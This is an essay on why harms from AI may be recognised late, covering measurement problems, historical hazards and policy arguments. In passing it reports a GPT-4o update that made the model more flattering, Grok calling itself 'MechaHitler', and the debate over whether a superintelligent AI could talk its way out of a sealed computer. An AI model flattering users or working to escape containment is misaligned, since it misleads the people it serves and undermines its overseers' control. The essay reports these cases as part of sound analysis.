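Incident databases can therefore show that a kind of harm has happened, often in useful detail, and give a minimum count, but they cannot show how common it is. New laws will help only a little. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring companies to report AI incidents, with New York's taking effect in 2027. The two American laws cover only a handful of developers and only extreme events, and none of the three requires authorities to publish the reports. To measure private or diffuse harms, researchers need surveys and company data instead.

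### What research on social media shows about AI

Social media is the closest precedent for a technology that billions of people use every day and that adapts to them. Li, Jiang and Liu cite a study in which people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again, although the study did not measure whether they felt angrier. One hypothesis is that a chatbot might reinforce its users' behaviour in a similar way, perhaps more strongly, because it can write each reply for one person and may remember what that person said last month. Research on social media suggests what to look for in AI, but it cannot show whether AI has the same effects or how large they are.

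Social media shows how long it can take to trace a harm to its cause. The mental health of American teenagers has deteriorated since about 2012, and researchers still disagree about how far social media is to blame. Sceptics point to randomised trials in which people who gave up social media felt only slightly better. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that these trials did not test the disputed claim, which is about what happened when nearly all teenagers joined and stayed for years. The trials typically measured what happens when one person quits for a few weeks, after years of use, while that person's friends carry on. Felton does not endorse the disputed claim, and thinks economic conditions may also have harmed teenagers' mental health.

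Stopping use of a technology may not undo its effects, so a trial in which people stop can miss them. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) imagine a trial in which long-standing users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, stop for a week. They would forget very little, but that wouldn't mean years of lessons had taught them little. Short trials can even show an effect in the wrong direction. Smokers who quit become irritable and put on weight in the first two weeks, so a trial of that length might suggest that smoking was good for them.

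Effects are also harder to measure when people influence one another. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an experiment during an American election in which Facebook showed users a message that let them announce they had voted and told them how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the users who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. A study that looked only at the first group would have found less than a fifth of the total effect.

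The same problem could make a harmful use of AI look beneficial. Suppose nearly all job applicants use AI to send out hundreds of polished letters, and employers respond by ignoring letters from people they don't know. An applicant who stops using AI will send fewer letters and do worse. Researchers who randomly assigned individual applicants to use AI or go without it would conclude that it helps, even if all applicants would have been better off had nobody used it.

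Felton suggests that researchers could study widespread access to generative AI by randomly assigning whole groups. Some schools might adopt an assistant a year before others, for example. Such trials are expensive because pupils at the same school resemble one another, so each extra pupil adds less information. If *m* pupils take part at each school and *ρ* is the correlation between schoolmates' results, the trial needs

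1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

times as many pupils as one that assigns them individually. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.05, that is about six times as many. Even then, the trial would miss effects that spread between schools or through the job market.

### Missing baselines

To measure a change, researchers need a baseline, which is a record of how things were before it. The colonoscopy studies had one because the researchers knew how often doctors had found growths before the software arrived. Few people kept comparable records of how often office workers thought through a difficult argument by themselves, and researchers cannot collect those records for 2021 now.

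The choice of baseline can also change whether AI appears to have caused harm. In PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, average mathematics scores fell by almost 15 points between 2018 and 2022, and nearly all the pupils took the 2022 test before the release of ChatGPT. Someone who compared a later year with 2018 might therefore blame AI for a fall it did not cause. If the baseline were 2022, pupils' recovery from the pandemic could hide a harm that AI did cause.

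People's idea of what is normal shifts too. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the baseline. If three successive generations each saw stocks fall by a fifth and thought that tolerable, about half the fish would be gone. Teachers who started work in 2025 have only taught classes with access to chatbots, so they may not notice what has changed.

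### When nearly everyone uses AI

Without a baseline, researchers can compare people who use AI with people who do not, but this becomes harder as AI spreads. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, imagines a country where everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers comparing individuals there would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because the sick and the healthy would smoke the same amount.

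Comparing people who use AI with people who don't becomes difficult well before everyone uses it. To measure the difference between the two groups equally precisely, a study needs a random sample about 25 times as large when 99% of people use AI as when half do. The few non-users may also be older, poorer or more suspicious of technology than users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think it is already essentially impossible to find a representative group of people who don't use social media.

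One way to look for slow harms is to compare countries with different levels of AI use. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But these countries also differ in income, schooling and many other factors that could explain a difference in outcomes.

Researchers can create a comparison group by asking people to stop using AI, but only if people are willing. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers take 19% longer to complete tasks in early 2025. That August, it began a larger trial in which it again chose at random whether a programmer could use AI for each task. METR (2026) reports that more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of the programmers surveyed, 30% to 50% held back some tasks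 for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put some people off as well.

Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the new data very weak evidence of how much AI speeds programmers up, and thinks the true effect is probably larger. If all tasks were equally long and AI halved the time needed for a third of them without affecting the rest, it would save programmers about 17% of their time. But if they held back every task in that third from the trial, it would find no effect.

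This problem probably hid a benefit in METR's trial, but it could also hide a harm. People who are deeply attached to an AI companion may be the least willing to join a study that takes it away, so a study of dependence could miss the most dependent people.

### Averages that hide a minority

A study that reports only a technology's average effect can find almost nothing even when the technology affects many people. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, asked teenagers about their mood and social media use six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, 46% felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. If those who felt better had each gained one point on a well-being scale and those who felt worse had each lost four, the average would have risen by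 only 0.06 points.

Testing smaller groups separately can produce false alarms. A researcher who tests 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. The harmed group may also change over time. *Changing or stable?* compares social media's effects on the same adolescents' well-being in two studies. The correlation between the effects found in the two studies was only 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match. Either different adolescents were affected at different times, or the measurements were too imprecise to identify those at risk.

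### Products that change during a study

A five-year study that began when ChatGPT was released would still be running. Its participants would have started with GPT-3.5 and might now be using AI agents. If the study found a harm, it would be hard to tell which AI system had caused it or whether current systems still did. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, quoted by the University of Cambridge, says that technology products change daily or weekly, so research can be out of date before it is finished.

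Partly for this reason, most studies of AI are short. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found more than a decade of long-term and experimental research on screens and smartphones, but the work on AI was mostly theoretical papers and studies that observed people only once. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should correct the recurring faults of earlier work on young people's mental health before they repeat them in studies of AI.

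Studying features that outlast any one version of a model would help. For example, researchers could randomly vary how readily a chatbot agrees with its users, and repeat the experiment on each new model. Results from one model would remain useful after the company withdrew it.

### A small effect on a billion people

A standard formula gives the number of people a study needs to detect a rare harm. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 people suffer a certain illness each year, and that AI raises the number to 11. A researcher wants to compare a group that uses AI with an equally large group that doesn't. The study should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, known as 80% power, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

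*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 0.0010 and 0.0011. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 1.6 million people in each group. Yet among a billion users, one extra case per 10,000 people means 100,000 extra cases a year.

Studies approaching this size are possible where governments keep good records. In 2019 Danish researchers used national registers to follow 657,461 children and found no increase in autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. They could do this because the registers recorded who had received the vaccine, but no national register records who uses AI, or how much. Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and Matias have proposed adding information about AI's involvement to existing registers, such as death records.

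A large study reduces chance errors but not bias, so its size alone would not show whether AI use caused the illness in the example. The illness is only 10% more common among AI users, and a difference that small could easily arise because users are younger, lonelier or more likely to see a doctor.

A study may have too few participants to detect a small effect that still does a lot of harm across everyone exposed. An extra risk of one in 10,000 may be negligible for one person deciding whether to use AI, but the total harm depends on how many people are exposed. Rose gives an example from medicine. Mothers under 30 each had a very low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but there were so many of them that they had half of all affected babies. Mothers of 40 and over, whose individual risk was much higher, had only 13%.

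The objection is also right that a study's failure to rule out a harm is no evidence that the harm exists. People could imagine any number of undetectable harms, and AI might equally prevent 100,000 cases a year without anyone noticing. To take a particular harm seriously, people need some other reason, such as a plausible mechanism or signs of harm in heavy users.

A study that finds no cases of a harm still puts an upper limit on how common it is likely to be. If none of 10,000 users suffers a certain injury in a year, the true rate is probably below three in 10,000, because at any higher rate there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Among a billion users, a rate below that limit could still mean almost 300,000 injuries a year.

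Delay is most costly when a harm is growing. If it doubles every *d* months and the recognition lag is *t* months, it will grow by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

before people agree on what is happening. A harm that doubles every six months becomes eight times larger during an 18-month lag, and recognising it six months sooner would halve its size at that point. Such growth cannot last indefinitely. With more than a billion users among about eight billion people, the number of users can double at most three more times, so any further growth would have to come from heavier use or more harmful systems.

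A harm also becomes easier to detect as it grows. If AI caused eight extra cases of the illness per 10,000 people instead of one, a study would need only about 34,000 people in each group. But by then, a billion users would have 800,000 extra cases a year.

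## Why early warnings go unheeded

Harms can continue long after people detect them. Inspectors and doctors had evidence that asbestos and tobacco were harmful decades before governments did much about either. Other harms continued because nobody had noticed them. Better measurement can help with those, but it may do little about harms that people already know of and tolerate.

### Unnoticed harms and ignored warnings

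The drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) did harm that doctors failed to notice for more than 20 years. From the 1940s they prescribed it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and it caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters. Experiments on animals in the 1930s had already suggested that such drugs could cause cancer, but nobody looked at the daughters until 1971, when Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston compared eight young women, nearly all of whom had this cancer, with 32 healthy ones. The mothers of seven of the eight had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the other 32 mothers had. Within months, the American drug regulator warned doctors against giving DES to pregnant women.

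Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999, although Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, had reported the "evil effects" of its dust in 1898. *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes of case histories published by the European Environment Agency in 2001 and 2013, describes the case. By 1930 a government study had found scarred lungs in two thirds of the long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only manufacturing and inspectors enforced them poorly.

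The table lists asbestos with three other hazards. Several of the dates for smoking and computer networks come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested.

| Hazard | Early credible warning | Wide agreement on the danger | First official measure | Action against most of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1930 for scarred lungs, 1960s for cancer | 1931, dust controls | 1999, ban |
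| Smoking (United States) | 1950 | 1964 | 1966, warning on packs | 1998, settlement with the states |
| Ozone-depleting gases | 1974 | 1988 | 1978, American ban on most uses in spray cans | 1989, Montreal Protocol in force |
| Insecure computer networks | 1967 | 1988 | 1988, emergency response team | None yet |

Some of these dates are debatable. The share of American adults who smoked had already fallen from about 42% to 24% by 1998, so that year's settlement, which cost tobacco companies more than $200 billion over 25 years, came late in a gradual decline. But for both asbestos and smoking, most of the delay came after scientists had good evidence of harm. Governments acted earlier on the ozone layer, signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before most scientists were sure of the cause. Agreement was easier because only a few companies made the suspected gases, and the largest, DuPont, expected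 to sell substitutes.

Delay does more harm when illness follows exposure by decades. Asbestos cancers typically appear 20 to 50 years after a person breathes the dust, and one of them, mesothelioma, still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain. *Late lessons* cites a Dutch estimate that 34,000 victims would have been spared if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993.

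Histories like these feature warnings that proved right, so they cannot show how often early warnings are false.

### Doubt, cost and early design

Tobacco companies deliberately prolonged the delay. Their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. They also lobbied for a mild warning on packs, and against a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. Oil companies behaved similarly, according to Bommasani and colleagues. In 1980 an engineer told a task force of the American Petroleum Institute that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

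Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share these motives, and many have published safety policies. In both situations, though, the companies know far more about their products than outsiders do. For example, Anthropic redacted material from METR's study of its AI research.

Warnings can also go unheeded without any deception. The internet's designers built it for a small community who trusted one another. A 1976 article reported 339 computer crimes with an average loss of $544,000 and argued that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who reportedly wanted to count the machines on the internet, released a program that copied itself out of control and infected 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, and the Defense Department funded a team to coordinate responses to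 future attacks. But the internet's design stayed the same, because so many systems already depended on it.

Sometimes the public resists a remedy. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws to make people wear them.

### Problems that decision-makers do not understand

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI safety for more than two decades, thinks work on well-understood dangers can make neglected ones worse. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a problem they understand remains open, but they may well deploy it with an illegible problem unsolved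 because they do not know of any reason to wait.

If a company delays deploying an AI system only for problems its leaders understand ("legible" problems), solving one of them removes a reason to wait. Suppose researchers need six years to solve a legible problem and ten to solve an illegible one. The company will deploy after six years, and people will live with the illegible problem for four. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in three years, the company will deploy then, and people will live with the illegible problem for seven. If somebody instead explained the illegible problem to the leaders, they might wait the full ten years. Dai therefore considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it.

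In one small example, OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, but their concern was too vague to delay the release.

### Possible suffering in AI systems

Dai's essay gives no example of an illegible problem, partly because most readers would dismiss a good one. Whether AI systems could suffer is an illegible problem. If some did, nearly all the usual ways of discovering a harm would fail to detect it.

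Scientists have no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, because they disagree about what produces it in people. Some theories tie it to the way a brain processes information, which a computer might share, and others tie it to living bodies. A language model's own statements are weak evidence, because it learns from human writing to describe feelings whether or not it has any, and developers can train it to claim or deny them. A model also cannot complain to a regulator, and the company that owns it would have to pay much of the cost of protecting it.

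The uncertainty about whether language models can suffer somewhat resembles past uncertainty about newborn babies. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic because they believed babies' nervous systems were too immature for them to feel or remember pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a small randomised trial in which premature babies given a strong painkiller during surgery had weaker stress responses and fewer complications, and this changed medical practice. Doctors knew what signs of pain to look for because babies have human nerves and hormones, but nobody knows what the corresponding signs would be in a language model.

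AI suffering could occur on a very large scale. If a billion people each had ten conversations a week with AI, there would be 520 billion conversations a year. Someone who weighed harms by their probability, and thought there was a one in 1,000 chance that these conversations involve suffering, would be as concerned as if 520 million of them certainly did. The one in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and the actual chance may be lower. The same reasoning would also give great weight to the possibility that AI systems enjoy their work.

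Dai's argument applies to the possible suffering of AI models. A company that stops its model from helping people build weapons can sell it more widely and run many more copies, without anyone knowing whether they can suffer. If users dislike a model that talks about distress, its developer can also train it to stop, which removes some of the little evidence researchers have. Some safety methods, such as deceiving a model to see how it behaves, would raise ethical problems if the model had interests.

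The possible suffering of AI systems has become somewhat easier to recognise as a problem. Anthropic hired a researcher to work on the welfare of AI models in 2024, and a year later it let some Claude models end abusive conversations. These measures have few drawbacks. Stronger ones could do harm if AI systems feel nothing, for instance by restricting safety tests that protect people. If a later theory showed that the models of the 2020s had suffered, it would be too late to help them.

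### Whether leaders would wait at all

Readers of Dai's essay objected that leaders often go ahead despite problems they understand. One pointed out that in July 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the US Defense Department announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if somebody showed them that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

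If the objection is right, work on well-understood problems does good. Suppose competition forces the company in the earlier example to deploy after three years, whether or not the problems are solved. At the normal pace of research, people would live with the understood problem for three years and the other problem for seven. Extra researchers working on the understood problem would spare people those three years with it. If a year with either problem does equal harm, this extra work does more harm than good only if leaders are more likely than not to wait for a solution before deploying.

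Dai replied by narrowing the argument to problems that are likely to delay deployment whether or not leaders understand them. The argument then still holds, but it applies to less research. According to Dai, the problems that stop a release at most companies are ones such as a model that helps terrorists on demand or expresses a wish to exterminate humanity. Work on most other safety problems would not bring deployment any closer.

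Some legible problems may also have to come first. Dai credits Paul Christiano with the counterargument that making today's models behave builds the knowledge and skills to control much more capable ones. Another commenter worried that the essay would draw scarce researchers from urgent problems to obscure ones that people had neglected for good reason. In a comment on Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a reader proposed that researchers record how long they had spent trying to explain how each problem could lead to a catastrophe, and worry less about it the longer they failed. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but researchers using it would have underestimated the danger of DES, whose worst effects took a generation to appear.

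The follow-up also suggests that people could persuade leaders that important problems they cannot see probably exist, instead of explaining every obscure problem to them. Leaders would then hesitate even if every known problem were solved. A commenter answered that companies almost always choose profit and that the remedy was to spread power over AI more widely. Dai replied that many smaller developers would still compete with one another, and that governments would have to override the market through regulation and international agreements. This reply concedes much of the objection, because leaders who understood a danger would still need rules that also bound their competitors.

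### Waiting for a fire alarm

People may also fail to act because each is waiting for others to react first. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, illustrates this with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students on their own reported the smoke 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had been as likely to report it as those on their own, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups, but someone reported it in only three groups out of eight. Each student apparently tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so they all saw calm faces.

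Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a fire alarm works mainly by letting people leave a building without looking foolish. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it. He thinks AGI will have no such alarm. Every sign that it is close will be open to dispute, and people who act on one will risk embarrassment until very near the end.

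The record of AI milestones largely supports him. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* recounts that people had proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as signs that AGI was near. Machines passed each of them without general agreement that AGI was near. People still disagreed after AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

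Critics often call it moving the goalposts when people play down a task once a machine has mastered it. Yudkowsky thinks this reaction is partly reasonable, because the first impressive task a machine masters is likely to be one that people had wrongly thought hard. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned less about AI than about chess, which turned out not to need general intelligence.

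Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, doubts that people need an alarm. She argues in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people have taken great care over climate change, the ozone layer, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons without any single moment when worrying became acceptable. Alarms can also be partly effective, for instance by giving cautious people an excuse to leave a building without seeming afraid. For AI, surveys of researchers and warnings from well-known people can have some of this effect, and people could deliberately create more alarms.

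Events since 2021 fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's on this point. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 did not show when AGI would arrive, but within a year hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and 28 countries had discussed AI safety at a summit in Britain. Worrying about AI had become respectable even though people still disagreed about the timing. That does not guarantee adequate action, however. Grace's list includes climate change, where emissions kept rising for decades after scientists raised the alarm.

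Both writers are mainly concerned with AGI. Slower harms provide even less that could serve as an alarm. A profession, for example, can lose its skills gradually, with no single day marking the loss.

### Whether a small disaster would help

Many people expect a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from. The sedative thalidomide was one for the United States. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects. The American regulator Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it, so most of the victims were in other countries. Congress nevertheless passed much stricter drug laws within a year, helped by a bill Senator Estes Kefauver had already drafted.

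The Morris worm of 1988 was also a warning, but it led to a prosecution and an emergency response team rather than a safer internet. A shock can also push countries to move faster instead of more cautiously. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States spent heavily on science and education and joined a space race. A frightening display of AI by one country could have a similar effect on its rivals.

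Dramatic harm linked to AI can produce action within a year or two when the victims are identifiable. In 2025, after the suicides of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18, OpenAI introduced parental controls, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. But these measures concentrate on minors and people in crisis. They do little for an adult who slowly stops seeing friends, and they may lead people to believe that the problem is solved.

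A warning shot is useful only if there is time to respond before something worse happens. The response to thalidomide took about a year, and governments agreed to restrict ozone-depleting gases two years after scientists discovered the ozone hole. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, even responses this fast could come too late.

### Hindsight and slow forecasts

Once people know how events turned out, they tend to think they would have seen the outcome coming. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told a particular outcome judged it more likely than those who read the same account without being told that outcome, even when Fischhoff had invented it. Histories of ignored warnings have the same effect because their readers already know which warning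 to look for.

Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they achieved it two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky concludes that "50 years away" often means only that the speaker does not yet see how to do something. However, these examples are striking partly because the forecasts were so wrong, and many other people who called a technology distant were right.

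Forecasters can also predict a technology well and still miss how people will respond to it. For years, researchers debated whether a superintelligent AI could talk its way out of a sealed computer. Companies instead connected models to the internet as soon as they were useful. Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned in 2015 that owners would be tempted to do this, but their warning attracted less attention than the debate about sealed computers.

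Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of them. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

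Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, has described his own forecasting errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. One of his mistakes was to expect scores to rise by a fixed number of points in each period, when he should have expected them to multiply. A hypothetical score that rises from 2% to 4% in six months will reach 10% two years after the start if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but 32% if it keeps doubling.

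Long-range forecasts are sensitive to the assumed rate of growth. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AGI would arrive, based on how much computing power it might need and how fast computing was growing. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her premises held up well, but that her central estimate, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. Suppose AGI needs ten billion times the effective computing power that trained GPT-3 in 2020. Reaching that level would take 33 years if effective computing power doubles every year, but only 14 if it grows fivefold every year.

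Todd's review probably overstates the pattern a little. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over, so a review in October will find more forecasts that were too low. For example, his own prediction that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annual revenue may turn out too high. The timing of the review cannot explain an error of nearly 30 years in a forecast about mathematics.

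People who underestimated what AI can do did not necessarily underestimate its effects on society. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that those who predicted rapid progress were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. The absence of such effects counts against forecasts of sudden economic upheaval. It is much weaker evidence against lost skills or hidden software faults, which can accumulate for years without reducing a country's output.

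## The argument for acting before harm is visible

If harms can build up for years before anyone sees them, waiting for clear evidence may allow serious damage. The argument for acting earlier has four premises: people will recognise some of AI's harms late, late action will achieve less than early action, useful measures are already available, and the expected downsides of those measures are smaller than those of waiting. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the last premise depends on quantities nobody has measured.

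### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee what it will do. Once its effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Tar solved that problem, but by the time people understood smog and congestion, they had built suburbs where life without a car was very difficult.

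The evidence dilemma applies the same idea to AI. The United Nations panel's version stresses the danger of delay. The version by Bengio and colleagues is more useful because it also specifies the danger of acting too early, which is "entrenching ineffective interventions".

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could easily correct, introduce them in small steps, and leave decisions to many separate groups that could learn from one another. He did not conclude that governments should restrict every new technology. His approach works well when mistakes show up quickly, but badly for a harm that goes unrecognised for ten years, because people cannot learn from an error they have not noticed.

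### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists can calculate the value of postponing a decision. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered projects that permanently destroy a natural area. Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 60, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. On average the valley is worth 50, so the dam looks better. But if people will learn the valley's worth in a few years, they can wait, then build the dam if the valley is worth nothing and keep the valley if it is worth 100. That plan is worth 80 on average, or 20 more than building now. The difference is the option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than 20.

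Arrow and Fisher's argument favours caution because people can build a dam later but cannot restore a flooded valley. Supporters of early action can apply the same reasoning to AI. If schools, hospitals and ministries reorganise themselves around AI, they may be unable to go back, so a slower start keeps more choices open.

Option value favours whichever side proposes the more reversible step, so opponents of early action can use the argument too. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out in 2000 that environmental rules also involve spending that nobody can recover, such as on equipment that cleans a power station's smoke, which gives governments a reason to wait for better information. A rule about AI can be just as hard to undo, because nobody misses a product that the rule kept from being invented, officials and consultants build careers on enforcing it, and large companies that can afford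 to comply may welcome the protection from smaller rivals.

### A worked example

Suppose a measure costs *c* = 10 and completely prevents a harm of *H* = 100, if the harm is real. The probability *p* that it is real is 20%. People who wait will find out, and will pay for the measure only if they need it, but by then it will avert only a fraction *r* of the harm. Let *k* be the extra cost of having acted on a false alarm. It is negative if people can recover part of what they spent, and positive if a mistaken rule goes on doing damage. The expected cost of acting early is

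*c* + (1 − *p*)*k*

and the expected cost of waiting is

*p*(*c* + (1 − *r*)*H*)

With these numbers, waiting costs 22 if late action achieves nothing and 2 if it averts the whole harm.

| What happens after a false alarm | *k* | Expected cost of acting early | Waiting is cheaper if late action averts more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recover half of what they spent | −5 | 6 | 80% of the harm |
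| People lose what they spent, and no more | 0 | 10 | 60% of the harm |
| A mistaken rule becomes entrenched | 15 | 22 | 0% of the harm |

The harm and its probability are the same in every row. When people can easily reverse the measure, waiting makes sense only if late action is very effective, but when the measure would become entrenched, waiting is better even if late action averts only 1% of the harm.

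The result also depends heavily on the probability. With *k* at zero and *p* raised to 50%, late action must avert more than 90% of the harm to justify waiting. Lowering *p* to 10% cuts that figure to 10%, and below about 9% waiting is always better. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations for this reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable records or an exact model for the dangers of AI, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

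A calculation of this kind can't settle what to do about AI, but it can show what people disagree about. Two people who expect the same harm with the same probability may reach opposite conclusions because one expects governments to repeal bad rules and the other doesn't.

The example assumes that people who wait are certain to discover a real harm, and that early action works perfectly. If there is only a 50% chance that they ever discover the harm, waiting costs at least 11, even if late action could avert all of it, so acting early at a cost of 10 is always better. If early action instead prevents only half the harm because people understand it poorly, acting early costs 20, and waiting is better as long as late action would avert more than 10% of the harm. Both assumptions are likely to be wrong for hidden harms, since people may never notice them and cannot easily design a remedy for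 something they have not seen.

### Failed predictions and successful warnings

The prediction that people will recognise some harms late is safe, but it is of little use unless somebody can identify which ones. Forecasts of technology's social effects have a poor record. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives several examples in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Early critics of the internet expected it to trap people in echo chambers, later ones expected targeted advertising to control their behaviour, and some researchers thought text from language models would be enough to destroy democratic institutions. In each case, the forecasters inferred the social effects from what the technology could do and paid too little attention to how people would use it.

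Lazar nevertheless defends a more modest way of looking ahead. Researchers should consider plausible extensions of today's systems, assume that institutions stay roughly as they are, and ask which features would make particular harms more likely, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. They can then change those features. For example, researchers can more easily identify a feature that makes it hard for users to end a conversation with a chatbot, and test a version without it, than predict that chatbots will make the next generation lonely, which no one can do.

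Lazar's best example is algorithmic bias. Researchers showed early on that machine-learning systems used to make decisions about people would discriminate against minorities if developers were careless. They also proposed ways to reduce the bias and campaigned against systems that nobody could fix. The harm so far has been smaller than readers of that research might have feared, and Lazar credits the warnings for this.

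Lazar's claim is plausible but hard to prove, because a heeded warning can look exactly like a false alarm. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong when the date changed, even in Italy and South Korea, which had spent much less. This suggests that some of the money was wasted, although those countries also benefited from corrections that software companies made for all their customers. To judge the claim about bias in the same way, researchers would need to compare places that heeded the warnings with similar places that did not.

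### How fast AI spreads

Lazar thinks looking ahead is most valuable when a technology improves quickly, soon reaches the public, could turn out very well or very badly, and is still open to influence. For AI, the most disputed of these conditions is how soon it reaches the public. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly enough for people to adapt. If so, late action could still achieve a lot.

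"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method from developing useful products, and both from the much slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, retrain their workers and organise production differently. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Regulators can also respond effectively after harm has occurred. Authorities introduced new curbs on trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes and automated trading probably played a part.

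The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and Lazar also doubts it. Electricity needed new factories, but a company can give existing customers a new model through a software update. By 2010, Facebook could apply a discovery about predicting users' clicks to 700 million people within months of its presentation at a research conference.

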